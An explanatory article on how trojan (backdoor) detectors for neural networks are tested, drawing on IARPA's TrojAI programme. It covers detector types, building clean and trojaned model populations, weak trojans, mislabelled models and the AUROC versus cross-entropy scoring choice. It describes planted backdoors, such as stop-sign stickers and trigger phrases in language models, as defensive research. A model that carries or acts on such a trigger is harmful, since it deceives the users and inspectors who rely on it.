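# Evaluating trojan detectors: metrics, choice of attacks and tests on unseen threats

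## What a trojan detector is and how it is tested

A trojan detector is a procedure, usually a computer program, that estimates whether someone has hidden a backdoor in a trained neural network. The backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that stays dormant until a particular feature appears in the input. Many organisations download their models or pay someone else to train them, so they cannot see how the training was done. A detector lets them inspect the finished model. Testing a detector is expensive because it requires a set of networks whose training history the tester knows but the detector's developers do not.

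The usual example of a trojan is a traffic-sign classifier. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find American road signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They then trained a second network on the same photographs plus some altered copies, in which they had pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto stop signs and changed the label to "speed limit". The second network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for the first network. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the second network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

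An ordinary accuracy test misses the trojan. A buyer tests a network on held-out images and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some target. None of those images contains a yellow square, so the test never triggers the trojan, and adding more ordinary images would only measure the same accuracy more precisely. The gap of 0.7 points doesn't help either, because the buyer has no version without the trojan to compare with. The gap can also disappear: a version that Gu and colleagues built with a picture of a flower as the trigger scored 90.2% on ordinary images, slightly above the network without a trojan. Retraining may not remove the trojan either. When they retrained one of their trojaned networks to read Swedish signs, it got 74.9% of ordinary signs right but only 61.6% of those with the square.

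The feature that activates a trojan is its trigger, here the yellow square. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger appears, here to report a speed limit. A trigger can also be a colour filter over the whole image or a phrase in a text. It should be rare in normal use, as IARPA's *TrojAI* page points out, or users will notice the misbehaviour. (IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and TrojAI was its programme on trojans.)

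The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants, which was 90.3% for the yellow square. For attackers who want any wrong answer, *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on removing trojans, instead uses the formula 1 − (accuracy on triggered inputs ÷ accuracy on clean inputs). Its traffic-sign network had a clean accuracy of 85% and a success rate of 99.2%, which puts its accuracy on stickered signs at about 0.7%. However, a sticker makes a sign harder for any network to read. The accuracy of Gu and colleagues' unattacked network fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when the signs carried the square, so the formula would give it an attack success rate of 8.9%. A success rate should therefore be reported with a clean model's score on the same inputs.

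A clean model is one into which nobody has deliberately put a trojan. It may still be a bad model, which is much of why detection is difficult. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, notes that a network which keeps misreading one category may contain a trojan or may just have been poorly trained. Clean models also have adversarial examples, which are inputs optimised after training to fool them, and these can look very much like triggers. A model is labelled "trojaned" because of what somebody did to it, but a detector has only the resulting model to examine. False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme.

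### Three kinds of detector

Trigger inversion is a search for an input pattern that acts as a trigger. The program starts from clean inputs, such as photographs of stop signs, and alters them step by step until the prediction flips. It chooses each step using the network's gradients, which show how each small change to the input would move the output. A small pattern that flips the prediction for nearly every stop sign is probably a trigger. The method needs clean inputs and a lot of computing time. In one TrojAI round on object detection, where a model must locate and name things in a picture, teams had ten minutes per model, but several existing scanners needed about 50 hours, according to Reese and colleagues. A purpose-built program cut this to a few hundred seconds. The search also depends on an assumption about the trigger's form, so a program that looks for a compact patch can miss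 a colour filter. The method can also wrongly flag clean models, because some have natural features strong enough to flip predictions.

Weight analysis examines a model's parameters without running the model. One method sums each row of weights in the final layer, where each row corresponds to one class, and looks for an outlier. If a trigger sends all inputs to a single class, that class's row tends to have unusually large positive weights. Other methods compare the suspect model with a reference model. If the suspect is a retrained copy of a public model, the detector can subtract the public model's weights and study the difference. Networks trained from random starting weights have no such reference, and two of them may hold equivalent neurons in a different order.

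The order of a network's weights can greatly affect a detector's test results. Reese and colleagues describe a linear method that had an AUROC of 0.44 on traffic-sign networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. (AUROC is the probability that a random trojaned model gets a higher score than a random clean one, so random guessing gives 0.5.) Sorting the weights by size first, which removes their arbitrary order, raised the AUROC to 0.90. But sorting also discards the weights' positions, and it lowered the AUROC from 1.00 to 0.80 on one group of TrojAI image classifiers.

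A meta-classifier is a detector trained on whole networks labelled clean or trojaned. Its input can be weight statistics, the model's outputs, or patterns found by a trigger search, so it often builds on another detection method. It needs example models to train on, preferably many. The accuracy of one TrojAI team's meta-classifier, which classified inverted triggers, grew by about 10% for every tenfold increase in training models. TrojAI published 1,000 training models for its first round but only 12 for a round on large language models in April 2024. A meta-classifier learns whatever distinguishes the clean examples from the trojaned ones, including accidents of how the testers made them, and it may fail on an architecture or trigger that does not share those accidents.

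### One model is one data point

In a test of a trojan detector, each data point is a whole network, just as each data point in a test of an image classifier is a photograph. The detector may feed a network thousands of images or read millions of its weights, but it produces only one score for that network, which is either right or wrong.

Test sets are small because adding a data point means training or altering another network and checking that its trojan works. That April 2024 round had only 12 test models. The image-classification rounds had between 100 and 288, still far fewer than the thousands of images often found in machine-learning test sets. With so few models, a single miss can change the detection rate a lot. In a hypothetical test with 12 models, six of them trojaned, a detector that flags all six has a detection rate of 100%. If it misses one, the rate drops to 83%, and no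 rate in between is possible.

### How TrojAI ran its tests

IARPA presented the programme to prospective contractors on 26 February 2019 and published its call for proposals on 2 May. Work began in 2020, and the first round, on image classifiers, dates from that June. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of model and to removing trojans. The final report appeared on 23 January 2026. ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the teams that built detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, ran the test machines and worked on the evaluation with groups from Johns Hopkins University, Carnegie Mellon University and Sandia National Laboratories.

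Over the life of the programme the testers produced 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned. The smallest were networks of a few layers, the largest language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Adding up the rounds that Reese and colleagues list, including those on removing trojans, gives this distribution:

| Kind of model | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Language models for single tasks, such as judging sentiment or answering questions | 6,882 |
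| Image classifiers | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity models, such as malware detectors | 2,568 |
| Reinforcement-learning agents, which learn to act by trial and reward | 1,912 |
| Object detectors | 918 |
| Large language models | 194 |

Large language models make up 1% of the total, though they take up a quarter of the disk space. TrojAI provides extensive evidence about image classifiers and older, single-purpose language models, but little about the kind of model behind today's chatbots.

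For most rounds, the testers divided the models into three sets. They published the training models, with labels, so that teams could build and tune their detectors. The test and holdout models stayed on NIST's machines, and the holdout models served as a check on the test set. This check is necessary because teams get a score for every submission, and a team that keeps only the changes that raise its score will slowly fit its detector to the test models, even without access to them. TrojAI let teams submit roughly every 12 hours, while the 2022 challenge allowed only five submissions in total on the test set, according to its *Tracks* page.

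Each team packed its detector, with every library it needed, into a single file called a container and uploaded it. NIST's system copied the container to a virtual machine, cut off the network connection, ran the detector on the hidden models and posted the result on a public leaderboard. Teams from outside the programme could also enter.

Reese and colleagues reject sending the test models to the teams, though it would have been simpler, because people could then study the models by hand, and the programme wanted detectors that work without human help. Research code, which normally runs with its author watching, therefore had to run unattended. A bad score can thus mean a bad method or a software fault. Reese and colleagues think a bug probably caused one team's sudden poor result in Round 4, since the team submitted again almost at once.

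Time limits also affect the results. TrojAI's *Round 3 is Now Live!* (2020) announced 288 test models and an increase in the time limit for a submission from 24 hours to 36. The previous round had 144 test models, so the time allowed per model fell from ten minutes to seven and a half. Such a cut hurts a slow trigger search but has little effect on weight analysis.

At the end of the first round, NIST took the detectors that had passed on the test models and ran them on 100 holdout models. To pass, a detector needed a cross-entropy, a penalty for putting low probability on the right answer, below 0.3465. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists five results, of which three were below the threshold (0.225, 0.233 and 0.281) and two were above it (0.399 and 0.414). NIST concluded that the teams had collectively not overfitted the test set, which seems fair for the group, but it is harder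 to tell whether the two detectors that failed had overfitted. NIST's 95% confidence interval for the score of 0.399 extends below the threshold, so chance in the sample of 100 models could explain that detector's failure on the holdout models as well as overfitting could.

A result of this sort bears on three questions, and a good answer to one does not carry over to the others. The first is whether the detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones. The best entry in the first round did this well for small image classifiers with that round's triggers, with a holdout AUROC of 0.97. The second is whether the detector still ranks models well when the attack is new. Splitting one batch of models into test and holdout sets cannot test this, because both sets contain the same kinds of trojan. The testers have to keep a whole kind of attack away from everyone who builds or tunes the detector.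 The third is how far someone deciding whether to install a model can rely on the detector's verdict. That depends on where the user sets the threshold and on how common trojans are among the models on offer. About half the models in TrojAI's collection had a trojan, whereas Reese and colleagues report no sign so far of a coordinated attack in public model repositories, where the programme also tried out its detection methods.

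## Assembling the clean and trojaned models

The choice of models in the test population largely determines how hard the test will be, and for which kind of detector. TrojAI's testers designed their population as an experiment to learn what makes a trojan hard to find. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, every network in the first round sorted invented traffic signs into five classes with an accuracy above 99%. The testers deliberately varied the architecture, the size of the trigger (about 6% or 20% of the sign) and the share of the target class's images that they poisoned (about 10% or 50%). They recorded other properties, such as the trigger's colour, without controlling them. None of the three controlled factors correlated strongly with the detectors' errors.

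### Task and architecture

Image tasks favour trigger inversion because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, which lets the search follow gradients back to the image. A language model's input is a sequence of discrete words or word fragments, so the search has to work on the numbers that represent them and then find real words that match. Weight analysis doesn't use inputs, so it is easier to move from one task to another.

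How much of the network the task uses matters more for weight analysis. Reese and colleagues argue that a network using all its capacity has little room for a backdoor, so tampering leaves visible marks, while a large network with an easy task has many spare parameters that can hide them. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports some evidence for this. On question-answering models from TrojAI's ninth round, its detector did better on Electra and DistilBERT than on the more complex RoBERTa. The three architectures differ in more than capacity, so this is only weak evidence that capacity is the cause.

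Results for the number of classes are also mixed. In the image round of September 2022, the better detectors correctly judged 76% of the models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of those with more, which fits the idea of spare capacity. In the February 2021 round, however, one team's detectors were more sensitive to low class counts and another's to high ones. Reese and colleagues attribute this difference to the teams' methods.

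Most detectors in the programme coped with changes of architecture, but an average over teams can hide one team's weakness. In the September 2022 round, one team's detectors correctly classified 95% of the ResNet-50 models (a standard image network) but only 67% of the MobileNet v2 models (a smaller design). Testing only on ResNets would have missed this weakness. It is therefore worth including several architectures and reporting a score for each.

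### How many models, and how many trojaned

A meta-classifier needs more training models when those models are more varied. Huster and colleagues' meta-classifier compares the same weight across many networks, so it needs a separate classifier for each architecture. TrojAI's ninth round had 210 training models spread over nine combinations of task and architecture, or about 23 for each classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly. When the researchers added the round's test models to the training data and scored the classifiers on the holdout models, all nine reached an AUROC of at least 0.6, with an average of 0.77. They estimate that the method generally needs about 50 training models.

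TrojAI's testers deliberately published fewer training models as the programme went on, in some cases one clean and one trojaned, because a real user may have few examples to learn from. A trigger search can still work with so few models because it uses them mainly to set its threshold, but a typical meta-classifier has almost nothing to train on.

Each image classifier took five to ten hours to train on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, the 288 test models of the February 2021 round needed between 1,440 and 2,880 processor-hours. Few research groups can afford this for every paper, so published collections of models are valuable. Edraki, Karim and colleagues released more than 3,000 clean and trojaned models in *Odyssey* (2020), arguing that researchers test on a narrow set of attacks when they have no common benchmark.

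Even a large population of models covers only a tiny fraction of the possible configurations. For the February 2021 round, Reese and colleagues counted about 900 million combinations of the settings that the testers could control and that seemed relevant to detection. The analysis covered about 300 models, or 0.00003% of the combinations. Training models for the rest on one processor would take more than 500,000 years.

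A sample this sparse can still show the effect of one setting at a time. Suppose 300 models vary in ten settings with two options each. Each option appears in about 150 models, which is enough to compare the two. But the settings have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so at least 724 never occur. If a detector fails only when a small trigger, a large network and a high learning rate occur together, the test may never reveal that failure.

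Testers also can't reliably compare single settings if they let them vary freely. In February 2021 they did not control how often fog and rain appeared in the training images. Low values were far more common than high ones, so Reese and colleagues could draw no firm conclusion about the effect of weather. In September 2022 the testers controlled the frequency, and the detectors correctly classified 86.7% of the models trained with little fog and 83.9% of those trained with more.

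In most populations, half the models are trojaned. This is a sensible way to divide a fixed number of models, because AUROC compares every trojaned model with every clean one. Splitting 100 models evenly gives 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, whereas ten trojaned and 90 clean models give only 900. The trojaned half has to cover all the attacks. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) describes test sets of 320 image classifiers, with 160 clean and 20 for each of eight attacks. Missing one trojaned model therefore lowers the detection rate for its attack by five percentage points.

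### Training from scratch or fine-tuning

A tester can train each network from random starting weights or fine-tune (further train) many copies of one public model. Networks from different random starts end up with very different weights, while fine-tuned copies stay close to their source and to each other, which makes a trojan's unusual changes easier to spot. TrojAI's testers found that fine-tuning made detection by weight analysis much easier, so they trained from scratch whenever they could to make the problem harder. This wasn't always feasible, and the object-detection rounds were among the first to start from public models. All the rounds on large language models did so.

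Reese and colleagues also report that trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. They attribute this to such models having no common reference, which explains why weight analysis does worse on them but not why trigger inversion should do better.

The detector of Huster and colleagues shows how much the starting point can matter. It treats each weight in a network as a possible clue. For each one, it measures how well that weight alone separates the clean training models from the trojaned ones, and it keeps the 1,000 best. It then calculates the probability of a trojan as

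p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b)),

where the x's are the chosen weights of the suspect model and the detector learns the a's and b from the training models. This is ordinary logistic regression. It works only if x₁ plays the same role in every network.

In networks trained from scratch, a weight's position usually doesn't have a consistent meaning, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places, along with their connections, the network computes the same thing. A layer of ten neurons has 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements, and random training may reach any of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trojan raises one weight to 5 while its neighbours stay near 1. In copies of one source model, the 5 might always be in third place, so a detector can learn to use the third weight. In networks trained from scratch, the 5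 could be anywhere, so the third weight is nearly always about 1 whether or not there is a trojan. Sorting the weights by size removes this problem because the 5 then always comes last.

Huster and colleagues ran the same detector with and without sorting on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, all of which started from random weights, and on the fine-tuned models of TrojAI's September 2022 round:

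| Starting point | Network | Task | AUROC unsorted | AUROC sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Random weights | ResNet | Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | ResNet | Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | Vision transformer | German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 0.44 | 0.90 |
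| Fine-tuned | MobileNet | Signs in street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Fine-tuned | ResNet | Signs in street scenes | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned | Vision transformer | Signs in street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The pattern is clear but has exceptions. The unsorted detector was already perfect on the CIFAR-100 networks, whether or not they started from random weights. TrojAI's reinforcement-learning agents also started from random weights, but sorting did not improve detection. The AUROC stayed at 1.00 in one round and fell from 0.89 to 0.87 in another. It is also uncertain how much sorting hurts detection on fine-tuned models. On the public leaderboard for the September 2022 round, the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99, but in a round of fine-tuned question-answering models, sorting lowered the score from 0.97 to 0.81.

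Subtracting the weights of a shared source model helps when the detector then rescales each block of weights by its spread, because the rescaling applies to the changes that fine-tuning made. Without rescaling, the subtraction makes no difference to a linear classifier, because it shifts every model by the same amount. Subtracting the source weights raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.97 on the question-answering models and from 0.90 to 0.96 on a round of object detectors.

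So a high score for weight analysis on fine-tuned models is evidence about one threat, in which somebody downloads a well-known model, adds a trojan and uploads it again under a similar name. It is weak evidence about a supplier who trains a network from scratch. The tester should choose a starting point that matches the threat and use it for both the clean and the trojaned models. NIST's *llm pretrain apr2024*, the data page for a round of language models, states that half the models had all their weights fine-tuned and half had an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original weights unchanged. Such a mixture is useful only if the clean and the trojaned models each include both kinds. If every trojaned model had an adapter and no clean one did, a detector could get a perfect score by recognising adapters.

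### Admission rules and weak trojans

Poisoning sometimes leaves a network that does not respond to its trigger, so testers set minimum scores that a model must reach before it enters the population. For TrojAI's sentiment round of March 2021, in which the models judged whether a review was positive, NIST's *nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021* gives a minimum accuracy of 80% on ordinary text and 95% on text with the trigger. The testers also ran each trigger phrase through 100 clean models to check that its wording did not shift the sentiment by itself. Without that check, a phrase such as "utterly dreadful" could seem to have a high attack success rate in any model.

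TrojAI's testers trained 28,235 models that they did not use in a round, more than the 19,264 they did use. Many of the unused models were extras, so their number is not a failure rate. NIST released them under the title *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025), with a warning that they might be poorly trained.

The rejected models include weak trojans, which work only some of the time but may still be good enough for an attacker. If a trigger works 30% of the time and the attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A weak trojan may also need fewer poisoned examples and leave fainter traces. If the test population includes only strong trojans, we can't tell whether detectors find weak ones.

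Reese and colleagues tested this with leftover models from two rounds. The first was the question-answering round of August 2023, which required trojaned models to have an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely answers match the intended ones) above 0.75 on both ordinary and triggered text. They took models that passed on ordinary text but failed on triggered text. Most of these scored between 0.1 and 0.4 with the trigger, and none scored above 0.6. They then reran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024 on these weak trojans and the round's original clean models. The median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05.

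This result is reassuring, with two reservations. The median covers all submissions, including poor ones whose scores had little room to fall, though the researchers found no strong link between a detector's original score and the size of its fall. The group with weak trojans also contained slightly more models that did badly on ordinary text, which could have slightly raised the score of a detector that reacts to poor training.

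The second test used the language models of April 2024. To qualify, a model had to score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and each of its triggers had to have an attack success rate above 95%. Twelve leftover models kept their general ability, but all their triggers had success rates below 95%. Detectors from four teams had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the official test models, but their results on the weak trojans varied widely, and the worst was roughly chance.

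The triggers may explain part of the difference. The April 2024 models had learned fixed phrases and fixed replies, and the strong trojans could be detected because a model trained many times on "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase after the first word. A detector that relies on this habit has less evidence to use when the model has learned the phrase badly. The amount of training data may also have mattered. Teams had 120 example models in the question-answering round but far fewer in this one (two according to NIST's data page, 12 according to the programme's final report). Reese and colleagues did not test either explanation. The degree of weakness would, if anything, have produced the opposite result, because a trojan that worked 94% of the time would have counted as weak in the language-model round.

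The choice of detectors also makes the second result look worse. The question-answering test included every submission, while the language-model test used only each team's best. The reported language-model results are for the four detectors with perfect scores on a test set of only 12 models. Some of those scores were probably due partly to luck, so they were likely to fall even on a new set of strong trojans.

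Twelve models are too few to say how large the fall was. If the researchers compared them with the six clean models in the official test set, one clean model that outranked all the trojaned ones would lower the AUROC by a sixth. A detector guessing at random would usually score from about 0.2 to 0.8. A result near 0.5 therefore shows that a once-perfect detector has a problem with weak trojans, but the detector may still be of some use.

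All of these weak trojans were failed attempts at strong ones. An attacker who wanted a weak trojan would probably poison fewer examples, and the resulting model might be harder to detect than these heavily poisoned ones.

### Confounders and wrong labels

A detector can score well on a population without detecting trojans if the trojaned models differ from the clean ones in some other way. A common candidate is how well the models were trained. In *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020), Sikka, Sur and colleagues generated 810 digit classifiers, half of them trojaned, and discarded trojaned models that scored below 90% on triggered images. On ordinary images, the clean models had an average accuracy of 98.6% with a spread of 0.9 points. The trojaned models had a similar average, 97.4%, but a spread of 6.5 points. Some of them must have been much less accurate than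 a typical clean model, and a program that flagged inaccurate networks would have caught those without checking for a trojan.

A tester can easily check whether the clean and trojaned models differ in their error rates on ordinary inputs by treating each model's error rate as a detector's score and calculating the AUROC. If the AUROC is well above 0.5, error rate alone partly reveals which models are trojaned. The same check works for training time, file size or any other recorded property.

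TrojAI's testers tried to prevent the problem by demanding high accuracy and by training models to resist adversarial examples, but teams still had to write filters for false alarms that were often ordinary misclassifications. Public repositories also contain badly trained networks, so a false-alarm rate measured on excellent clean models may be too low for a user who has to inspect mediocre ones. Testers also cannot predict how model accuracy will affect detection. In February 2021 detectors struggled more with trojaned models of low accuracy, while in September 2022 they struggled more with those of high accuracy.

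Some labels are wrong. In TrojAI's first round, a software bug left four training models and two test models labeled "poisoned" even though they had no trigger. The test set had 50 models with that label, so a perfect detector would appear to miss 4% of them.

The sentiment round of March 2021 had the opposite error on a much larger scale. While packaging the models, the testers accidentally contaminated some of the clean ones with a trigger. NIST lists 158 of these among the 1,656 training models, 47 among the 504 test models and 38 among the 504 holdout models. According to the test set's record, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2021), half of the test models were meant to be trojaned, so 47 of the 252 supposedly clean models, or 19%, were contaminated.

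Suppose a detector recognises every trigger and gives the 47 contaminated models the same range of scores as the trojaned ones. It still ranks the 205 truly clean models below all the trojaned models, but it separates the other 47 from the trojaned models no better than chance. Its AUROC is (205 × 1 + 47 × 0.5) / 252, or about 0.91, and its false-alarm rate is 19% at a threshold that catches every trojan. Contamination also harms a meta-classifier during training, because it learns from the wrong labels in the training set.

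NIST advises researchers to ignore this round and use the next one, which has similar models. Reese and colleagues left it out of their analysis of the detectors, partly for this reason and partly because teams had solved it immediately. The contamination happened during packaging, after the testers had checked the models' accuracy. Running every packaged model, including the clean ones, on inputs with the round's triggers would probably have exposed it. The same check on the first round would have found the six models that had no trigger.

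## Scoring with AUROC and cross-entropy

According to *Submission*, NIST's instructions for teams in the TrojAI programme, a detector's score for a model is the probability that the model contains a trojan. TrojAI has used two main measures to summarise the scores for a whole test set in a single figure, AUROC and cross-entropy. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the models, while cross-entropy depends on the scores themselves. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and a competition's choice of measure influences what teams work on.

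We can calculate AUROC and cross-entropy by hand for an invented test set of eight models. The detector gives the four trojaned models scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four clean models scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1.

### AUROC

To calculate AUROC, compare every trojaned model with every clean one and count how often the trojaned model has the higher score:

AUROC = (wins + ½ × ties) / (n_T × n_C),

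where n_T and n_C are the numbers of trojaned and clean models. Four of each make 16 pairs. The trojaned models with 0.9 and 0.8 outrank all four clean models, the one with 0.6 outranks three, and the one with 0.3 outranks two. That makes 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 wins and no ties, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81.

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. With the threshold above 0.9, the detector flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up by a quarter each time it passes a trojaned model and right by a quarter each time it passes a clean one. The area under the curve is made up of four columns, one for each clean model, and each column's height is the share of trojaned models that outrank that clean model. The heights are 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1, which again average 0.81.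 Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this link between area and ranking to radiologists, who wanted to know how well doctors could tell diseased patients from healthy ones on a scan. The link holds for any distribution of scores.

Calculating AUROC from a limited set of thresholds can slightly change the result. NIST sends each team a file with the results for thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. If the eight scores were a hundred times closer to 0.5, 0.9 would become 0.504 and 0.7 would become 0.502. Their order would be the same, but 0.50 would be the only threshold in the file that separated any of them. Models on the same side of 0.50 would count as tied, and an AUROC calculated from the file would be 0.75.

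If the AUROC is below 0.5, the level of random guessing, clean models tend to score higher than trojaned ones. Reversing all the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8. Huster and colleagues use this when selecting weights for their linear detector. They keep the weights whose individual AUROC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction, because a weight that is consistently lower in trojaned models is as informative as one that is consistently higher. They use the labels of the training models to determine the direction for each weight. But reversing a finished detector because of a bad test result uses the test labels to build the detector. Values just below 0.5 are also often due to chance. The unsorted version of the same detector got 0.48, 0.45 and 0.47 in three tests on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, and chance could produce all three values even with 100 clean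 and 100 trojaned networks.

### Cross-entropy

Cross-entropy looks up the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer for each model, takes the negative logarithm, and averages the results:

CE = −(1/n) × Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)].

Here n is the number of models, p is the detector's probability of a trojan, and y is 1 for a trojaned model and 0 for a clean one. Lower cross-entropy is better. The trojaned model with p = 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and the one with p = 0.3 has a loss of −ln 0.3 = 1.20. The clean model with p = 0.7 also has a loss of 1.20, because the detector gave the correct answer, "clean", a probability of only 0.3. The eight losses add up to 4.09 and average 0.51.

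Changing the scores in various ways shows how the two measures differ. The table also includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between p and y. Like cross-entropy, it measures the probabilities themselves, but the squared difference for a single model is at most 1.

| Change to the eight scores | AUROC | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
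| Every score ten times closer to 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| The clean model's 0.7 becomes 0.9999 | 0.69 | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| The same score clipped to 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Every score is 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

In the second row the scores run only from 0.46 to 0.54. The order is the same, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the detector now assigns a probability barely above one half to most of its correct answers. In the third row, one clean model moves from third place to first. This puts two more of the 16 pairs in the wrong order, which lowers the AUROC, while the cross-entropy nearly triples because the loss on that one model is now −ln 0.0001 = 9.21. Clipping replaces every probability above some limit with the limit itself (and likewise at the low end). Clipping the bad score to 0.99 halves its loss to 4.61 and doesn't change the ranking.

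Because cross-entropy uses a logarithm, a detector gets the lowest average loss by reporting the true share of trojaned models. Suppose that a group of models look the same to a detector and 80% of them are trojaned. If the detector gives them all 0.8, its average loss is 0.50. If it gives them 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and if it gives them 0.99 the loss is 0.93. A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match the true shares, so that 80% of the models to which it gives 0.8 are trojaned. Huster and colleagues therefore describe cross-entropy as a measure of both accuracy and calibration, and as a stricter test than AUROC.

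The most important reference point is the 0.69 in the last row of the table. A detector that answers 0.5 for every model, without examining any of them, scores −ln 0.5 = 0.693. TrojAI's early pass mark of 0.3465 is half of that. A detector that gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.89 for every model and is right 89% of the time would score almost exactly the pass mark. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a detector can score far worse than 0.69.

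A detector can pass without analysing every model. If it returns no answer for a model, perhaps because it has run out of time, NIST enters 0.5, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.693. Suppose a detector averages 0.1 on 60% of the models and returns no answer for the rest. Its overall cross-entropy is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.34, which passes. To guard against this when they later analysed which models were hard for detectors, Reese and colleagues excluded detectors that had analysed half of the models or fewer, and counted every answer of 0.5 as wrong.

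### Why TrojAI changed its main measure

TrojAI first used cross-entropy as its main measure and later switched to AUROC. In the early years, the leaderboard also showed the Brier score and AUROC, but its main table listed each team's submission with the lowest cross-entropy, as NIST's *Results* explains. If another submission from the same team ranked the models better but gave worse probabilities, it would appear only in the full list.

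Reese and colleagues explain the change. The early detectors were reasonably accurate when answers of at least 0.5 counted as "trojaned", but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. The teams then spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities to improve their scores, time they could have spent on finding trojans. They also quickly learned to clip the probabilities so that none was exactly 0 or 1. Without clipping, a detector that gives one clean model a probability of 1 has an infinite cross-entropy, even if it is right about the other 99 models in the test, and so scores worse than a detector that always answers 0.5.

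Clipping nearly always lowers the cross-entropy of a detector that is sometimes certain and wrong. Reducing a confidence of 0.9999 to 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss if the answer is correct and subtracts 4.61 if it is wrong, so clipping helps when more than about one in 460 of these confident answers is wrong. The best limit is the share of confident answers that are right, which is 0.98 for a detector that is wrong in one of 50 such cases.

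Reese and colleagues treat clipping mainly as a way to avoid penalties, and they say that cross-entropy encouraged teams to move their predictions closer to 0.5. Both are true, but the teams were not necessarily gaming the measure, because clipping is also a crude form of calibration. If a detector outputs 0.9999 and is wrong in one of 50 such cases, the correct probability is 0.98, and a user would be better off with it. Clipping also loses ranking information, because models with scores above the limit become tied. If a trojaned model scored 0.9999 and a clean one 0.995, clipping both to 0.99 would give the pair half credit in AUROC instead of full credit.

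Cross-entropy and AUROC can rank detectors differently, as the February 2021 round of image classifiers shows. Reese and colleagues looked at the detectors from that round with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and an AUROC of at least 0.85. Ten of these came from one team and averaged 0.326 in cross-entropy and 0.902 in AUROC. Four came from another team and averaged 0.368 and 0.912. The first team did better on cross-entropy and the second on AUROC, but the AUROC difference of 0.01 is too small to mean much with 288 models.

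### The case for each measure

The best argument for AUROC as the main measure in a research programme is that poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. If a detector's scores are all too close to 0.5, as in the second row of the table, anyone with some labelled models can rescale them without changing the detector. Rescaling can't help if the detector gives clean and trojaned models the same scores. A programme meant to find out which methods detect traces of a trojan should therefore evaluate ranking first.

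AUROC also doesn't depend on how many of the test models are trojaned, except through chance. Adding another 100 clean models of the same kind changes the number of pairs but not the expected share ranked correctly. Cross-entropy does change, and probabilities that are right when half the test models are trojaned need adjusting where trojans are rarer. Hanley and McNeil saw AUROC's independence as an advantage in medicine because they wanted to measure how well an imaging method could distinguish patients with a disease from those without it, regardless of how common the disease was or how serious each kind of mistake would be.

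Someone who has to decide about a single model has no other models to rank it against, so a score of 0.7 is of little use if they know only the detector's AUROC. In the invented example, a clean model scored 0.7. Shrinking the scores would have changed this to 0.52 without changing the AUROC. The user needs either a calibrated probability or a tested threshold, and AUROC provides neither. Repairing the calibration requires labelled models similar to the one under inspection, and these may not exist. In the TrojAI rounds with only one clean and one trojaned training model, nobody could estimate how often an answer of 0.9 is right.

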